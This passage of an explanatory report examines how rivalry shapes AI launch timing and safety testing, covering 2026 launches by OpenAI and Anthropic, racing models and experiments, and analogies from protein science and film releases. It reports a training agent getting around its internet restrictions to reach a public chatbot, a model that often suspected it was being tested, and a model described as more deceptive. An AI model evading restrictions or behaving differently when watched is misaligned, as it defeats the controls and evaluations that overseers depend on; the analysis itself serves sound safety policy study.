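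Limited computing capacity may also explain a delay. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%, so a fixed supply of chips could run only about 83% as much of that work as before. If the company was also short of chips for customers, a pause in training would free some for them. OpenAI gave no sign that this was its motive, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the dates alone.

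A delay can also be good publicity. A company that postpones a model because it is too good at hacking signals to customers that the model is powerful and to governments that the company can regulate itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks after its chief executive had backed a call for slower development, so the decision made him look consistent. But OpenAI also had to announce, on the eve of its own conference, that its next model was more deceptive than the last, so publicity seems an unlikely motive.

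A delay is more convincing when the company loses something by waiting, as it did with GPT-6.2, but it is still evidence about only one launch. Companies have reason to announce that they postponed a launch for safety but not that they hurried one, so a list of delays leaves out the cases that would support the opposite conclusion.

A late launch does not mean that the testers had enough time. Engineers can spend the extra weeks improving the model and still give testers the final version late, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI was still red-teaming Astra two days before its delayed launch.

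### The launches of 22 September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", so that safety measures could keep up with what models can do. Sam Altman supported him. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Critics saw a contradiction in the launches. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, wrote, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic earlier in the month, had already accused both companies of failing to act responsibly after the Hugging Face break-in. Because his warnings came before Amodei's call, the launches could look like a return to normal as soon as the attention had passed.

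Anthropic was under clear commercial pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reported that the company expected to list its shares within weeks. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027, so it had less reason to impress investors that week.

The companies could answer that they were selling existing abilities for less. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race* (Singh, 2026), Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Fable 5.1, and did most work about as well as that model. OpenAI priced Sol and Luna at half the promotional rate for the GPT-5.6 models. It attributed the lower prices to running the models more efficiently, including by reusing text that a model has already processed. Nolan agreed that none of the new models was a major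 step up in capability.

This answer is only partly convincing. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 nearly matched its flagship, so it still counts as a frontier model. OpenAI claimed that its cheaper models handled tasks substantially better than Anthropic's best. A price cut also changes the risk, since more people, including those with bad intentions, can afford to run a capable model for longer.

Anthropic seems to have accepted this when it chose the safeguards for Opus 5.5. It gave the model the same protections in cybersecurity, biology and AI development that it had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. The system sends requests it classes as risky to an older, less powerful model. Keeping the stronger safeguards on a cheaper product is to Anthropic's credit, since looser ones would have irritated fewer customers.

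Besides the outside evaluation, Anthropic cited its own alignment tests, on which Opus 5.5 did better than any of the company's earlier models. But it admitted that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running the same tests for more days would not solve this, because a model that recognises a test can behave well every time. Testers would need less recognisable tests or a way to inspect the model's internals.

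OpenAI's framework may have allowed it to do less new testing on Sol and Luna. The framework covers new releases whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address, and Astra's safeguards were less than three weeks old. Compressed or adjusted copies of a model usually need no additional safety measures, but only if the original stayed below the High level. Astra did not, so this exemption would not apply to Sol and Luna if OpenAI made them by compressing or adjusting Astra.

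The charge of hypocrisy depends on what the two chief executives had promised. A company can slow the development of its most advanced models and still launch cheaper ones it has already built. Ten days was also too short for either company to have changed much, and Opus 5.5 and Sol must have been nearly finished when Amodei published his essay. Holding them back would have given testers more time, but would not in itself have slowed the training of their successors.

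OpenAI's training did slow that week, but for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under a procedure OpenAI published in August, staff should pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. If this alert was of that kind, they stopped the run roughly two hours late.

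OpenAI launched Sol and Luna two days after the incident and disclosed the incident on 25 September, three days after the launch. It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. Nothing connects the research model in that incident with Sol or Luna. But judged by its launch dates, OpenAI would have seemed to be speeding up in the same week that it halted much of its most advanced work.

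## Models, experiments and other industries on releasing before a rival

A company that learns a rival's launch date can finish its tests or cut them short. Economists treat this choice as a trade-off between the value of launching first and the risk that the skipped tests would have removed. The choice depends mostly on who bears the losses if the model fails and how much notice the company has.

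### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to start safety tests on a near-final model. Four weeks of tests would leave a 10% chance of a serious failure after launch, and one week would leave a 20% chance. A failure would cost the company 20 and everyone else 100, in any unit of money. A rival will launch just after the first week of tests, and launching first is worth 3 to the company.

Launching after one week adds ten percentage points to the chance of failure. This raises the company's expected loss by 10% of 20, or 2, so it still gains 1 overall. Society's expected loss rises by 10% of 120, or 12. The prize offsets little of this, because much of what the company gains by being first comes from its rival. Even a company that knows the risks exactly can make this choice, because it ignores the five-sixths of the expected harm that other people bear.

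The company would instead wait if the prize were 2. It would also wait if it had to pay for more than a tenth of the harm to others, because its own expected cost would then rise above 3. If launching early gave it only a 60% chance of being first, the prize would be worth 1.8 on average, and the company would again wait.

Calculating results for other rival dates requires the risk at other lengths of testing. The table is based on the assumption that the risk halves with every three weeks of tests, which fits both figures above.

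| Change to the example | Gain from launching first | Company's extra expected loss | What the company does | Society's extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | launches after one week | 12 |
| Prize falls to 1 | 1 | 2 | tests for four weeks | 0 |
| Company pays 20% of the harm to others | 3 | 4 | tests for four weeks | 0 |
| Rival launches just after week two | 3 | 1.2 | launches after two weeks | 7.0 |
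| Rival launches just after week three | 3 | 0.5 | launches after three weeks | 3.1 |
| Rival launches in week six | 3 | 0 | tests for four weeks, then may hold back | 0 |
| Rival launches in two days | 0 | 2 | tests for four weeks | 0 |

The last row covers a company that needs at least a week to prepare any launch. Such a company can't win, so it has no reason to hurry.

When the rival is due to launch in week six, the company can launch as soon as its tests end or hold the finished model until just before the rival's launch. It waits if the extra attention is worth more than the two weeks of sales it would lose. In that case, rivalry delays the launch without shortening testing.

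The company needs only a small prize to justify a small cut. If the rival will launch in three weeks, a prize of just over 0.5 is enough to make the company skip the fourth week. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o the day before Google's conference could fit several rows of the table, because outsiders know the date but not the prize, the risk or the loss from a failure.

### When both companies can move

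In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two firms that each choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Unlike a conference date, neither firm's adoption date is fixed in advance. The first to adopt earns more until the other follows. Both would like to wait for a lower cost, but each can gain the advantage by moving just before the other, so the first adoption moves earlier until being first is no better than being second.

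In the AI case, falling risk takes the place of falling cost. Suppose two companies start the same tests on the same day and both plan to launch after four weeks. Either can win the whole prize by launching one working day sooner, which adds only about 0.1 to its expected loss. The other then has reason to launch a day before that. They stop moving their launches earlier when the extra expected loss for the company launching first equals the prize.

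| Prize for being first | Tests before the first launch | Risk of failure at the first launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 weeks | 15% |
| 2 | 1 week | 20% |
| 3 | less than a day | 25% |

With a prize of 3, the first company launches almost untested and gains nothing, because the extra risk offsets the whole prize. The second company has already lost, so it finishes its four weeks of testing.

This result holds only if each company can see the other's plans and respond at once. AI companies hide their dates and need days to prepare a launch, so they could hardly keep undercutting each other's launch dates. Anthropic reportedly undercut OpenAI in this way by 15 minutes in February 2026, but too late to affect testing.

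In theory, competition doesn't always make firms rush. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the advantage of being first is small, both firms may wait and adopt late together. Great uncertainty about a technology can also make rivals wait, because neither wants to start a race it might regret. Companies that launch against each other every month could reach a similar understanding tacitly, though regulators might object to an explicit agreement.

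### More teams, more information and less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it succeeds with 70% probability and otherwise causes a disaster.

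Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing to a team that succeeds depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own.

The table uses their formulas to give the probability of disaster when each team chooses its best response to the others. It sets maximum capability to 1, so a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as the most capable team gains from its skill.

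| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in every column. Risk is also higher when teams have information than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak can catch up only by taking risks. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the second team from overtaking it.

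AI companies learn a lot about one another from benchmarks and leaks, so they are closer to the right-hand columns than the left. But the information in the model is about a rival's strength, not its launch date. A company might know that its rival launches on Thursday without knowing how good the rival's AI model is.

The maximum capability in the model represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is high enough, teams that don't know their strengths take every precaution. Applied to launches, this means a company has little to gain from skipping two weeks of tests if its rival is half a year ahead, and more to gain if the two companies' AI models are nearly equal. OpenAI was half a year ahead of Meta when they launched on the same day in July 2026.

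The model also ends when one team wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that the winner's advantage lasts. In today's market the loser launches too, often on the same day, and the two companies compete again a few weeks later. The loser's AI can also do harm if its safeguards are weak, and a company can recover from coming second.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

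The company in the worked example avoids its own loss of 20 by waiting. Waiting does not give this protection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025). Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If it turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it.

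Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and S the share of the value that the second player gets. The first player expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it doesn't affect whether going first is better. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

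Tan compares this with two other thresholds. A player acting alone would deploy only when its own expected payoff is positive. A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player. The table uses a deployment cost of 10, a 90% chance of safety and nothing for the second player.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Value at which rivals race to deploy | Value at which a player acting alone would deploy | Value at which a planner would deploy |
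|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this range but does not change the racing threshold.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player who waits faces the same probability of catastrophe as one who launches, so its rival must be about to deploy something equally dangerous. In the worked example, the company would lose 20 whether its own model failed or its rival's did, so it would launch early for any prize that covered the cost of launching. But if a company's failure mostly hurts its own customers and reputation, waiting does protect it, and the size of the loss matters again.

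Players can also disagree about whose AI is safer. If a player thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of catastrophe and its rival's has 15%, with a catastrophe costing 100, it expects to gain an extra 5 from going first. That lowers the racing threshold from 11 to about 6. A developer that sincerely worries about its rivals' carelessness therefore has more reason to hurry, though it may be wrong about who is careless.

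Tan proposes two remedies. One is a deposit that players forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. In a winner-takes-all race, the deposit would have to equal twice the catastrophe's cost to each player. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the table's example with a catastrophe cost of 100, giving the second player a third of the value raises the racing threshold to 33, which matches the planner's.

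Ordinary launches differ most from Tan's race in how much the second player gets. A company that launches a day after its rival still sells its model, perhaps for nearly as much. If the second player gets 40% of the prize, the racing threshold is five times as high as in a winner-takes-all race, and at 50% the incentive to race disappears. Tan's race is between states for a lasting advantage, which a company doesn't get by launching a model a day earlier.

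Models also reach different conclusions about whether the prospect of a huge catastrophe can restrain anyone. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. They modelled players deciding whether to begin a race. In Tan's model, players are already racing and assume that their rival won't stop, so the two results don't contradict each other. In practice, the question is whether a company believes its rival would wait if the company did.

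### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can launch a model to some users before others. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the release of an AI model that can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. Defenders have to find it, write, test and release a fix, and wait for users to install it. The wait alone takes about nine weeks in their calibration. If both sides get the model on the same day, both speed up, but attackers still tend to finish first.

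The developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the model before everyone else does. In the calibrated model, equal access to increasingly capable AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders about as badly off as before. Early access for defenders lowered the frequency to 0.26. For each new AI model, some period of early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of 150 simulations. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best period was 12 weeks with one flaw at stake and 24 weeks with two.

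These durations are rough. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five expert personas to estimate the success rates for each step. They found no public data on what a week of delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of costs, and the best period became shorter as the cost rose.

Their developer has no rival, and they leave competition to future work. A rival would probably make each week's delay more costly, since customers could go elsewhere. If it released an equally capable model to everyone, it would probably also end the defenders' head start, whatever the first developer did, because attackers could use that model. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon to everyone 13 days after restricted releases. The calibrated model would recommend a far longer wait for a large jump in hacking ability, though defenders may not have needed that long for those two.

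Staged release lets a company respond to a rival's launch date without exposing everyone to a model at once. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release. But staging only determines who gets a model first, so a company could carefully stage the release of a model it had tested badly.

### Experiments on racing

Experiments can show how people respond to a race, which theorists have to assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) builds on a line of models that includes *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more and is slower. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, 340 completed the experiment.

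Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and after that had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

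Winners who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this loss was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices, from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting data did not hold. They had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. They added the 10% group later, and two-thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. In a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences in play between groups were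 no longer statistically significant.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose safe in all nine rounds of a typical game, each earns 59. A player who chooses unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. That choice carries a 10% chance of a setback at the highest risk level, so the player can expect about 99, compared with about 109 at the lowest level. Overtaking by a small margin, much like launching one day before a rival, therefore raised expected earnings substantially in every group.

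The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move. The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just chosen safe, and even that was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish causes.

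Every participant had a rival, so with no comparison group the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe. Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) included a group without rivals in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. Their participants gathered data before guessing an answer, and those who could lose to a competitor guessed on less information and were less accurate. This is closer to the question of testing before a launch, although a wrong guess in the game couldn't hurt anyone.

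AI companies also know much less about each other than the players did. The players saw their opponent's choice, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. An AI company sees a rival's launch date and perhaps a system card, so it can match the rival's speed but has to guess how much safety work the rival did. If it assumes the worst, it may cut its own tests even if the rival has not cut any.

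### Scientists racing to publish

Outside laboratory experiments, the best measurements come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data and how fine the detail is, and scientists can't easily manipulate these scores. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the scores to study whether competition to publish first leads to worse work.

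The researchers first estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, by predicting citations from facts such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of importance with projects at the 10th. The more important projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. On a bell curve, that would move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

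Hill and Stein tested whether quality fell with importance because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity changed their results little. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the government funds to solve a wide variety of proteins and which care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. If difficulty were the cause, quality should have fallen just as much with importance in both groups, but it fell more among the scientists who were competing. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, researchers whom Hill and Stein led to expect strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

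The prize for winning these races was fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations, and their 2023 draft of the study found that these teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. A race can therefore lower quality even when the winner doesn't take everything, which makes the result more relevant to AI companies than Tan's contest for permanent dominance.

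Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. AI developers also repair their products after launch, often more cheaply. Unlike a blurred protein structure, though, a model that gives dangerous advice can hurt people before it is fixed.

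The study measures competition over a whole project, regardless of how close together two teams finished. The scientists mostly couldn't see their rivals' progress, so they hurried throughout. If AI companies behave the same way, they may test too little before every important launch, and a comparison of launches close to a rival's with isolated ones would show no difference.

The study's method also can't be applied to AI, because no public archive rates how thorough safety tests are and no group of frontier developers works without commercial rivals.

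### Film studios and crowded weekends

Film distributors choose release dates with their rivals in mind and often announce them far ahead. In *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (2010), the economist Liran Einav estimated a model of how American distributors pick those dates. Each distributor wants a weekend when many people go to the cinema, but loses some of its audience to any film that opens at the same time. He concluded that distributors released too many films on the big holiday weekends and that moving some of them by a week or two would raise box-office revenue.

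Distributors can therefore release films close together because they all want the same weekend, even though each would prefer to have it alone. Releases would then cluster more than expected by chance, without anyone trying to release first. Clustering can also be a commercial mistake, so a close launch doesn't prove that the company gained from it. Lunar New Year is the nearest equivalent in AI, and the end of a quarter or a busy conference season may attract launches in the same way, but less strongly.

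Cinemas sell a large share of a film's tickets in its first weeks, but businesses can switch to a new AI model at any time and pay for it month after month. A crowded launch day should therefore cost an AI company less than a crowded weekend costs a studio, so the company has less reason to avoid its rivals' dates. Moving a finished film by a week also doesn't change the film, whereas bringing an AI launch forward could shorten testing for dangerous abilities.
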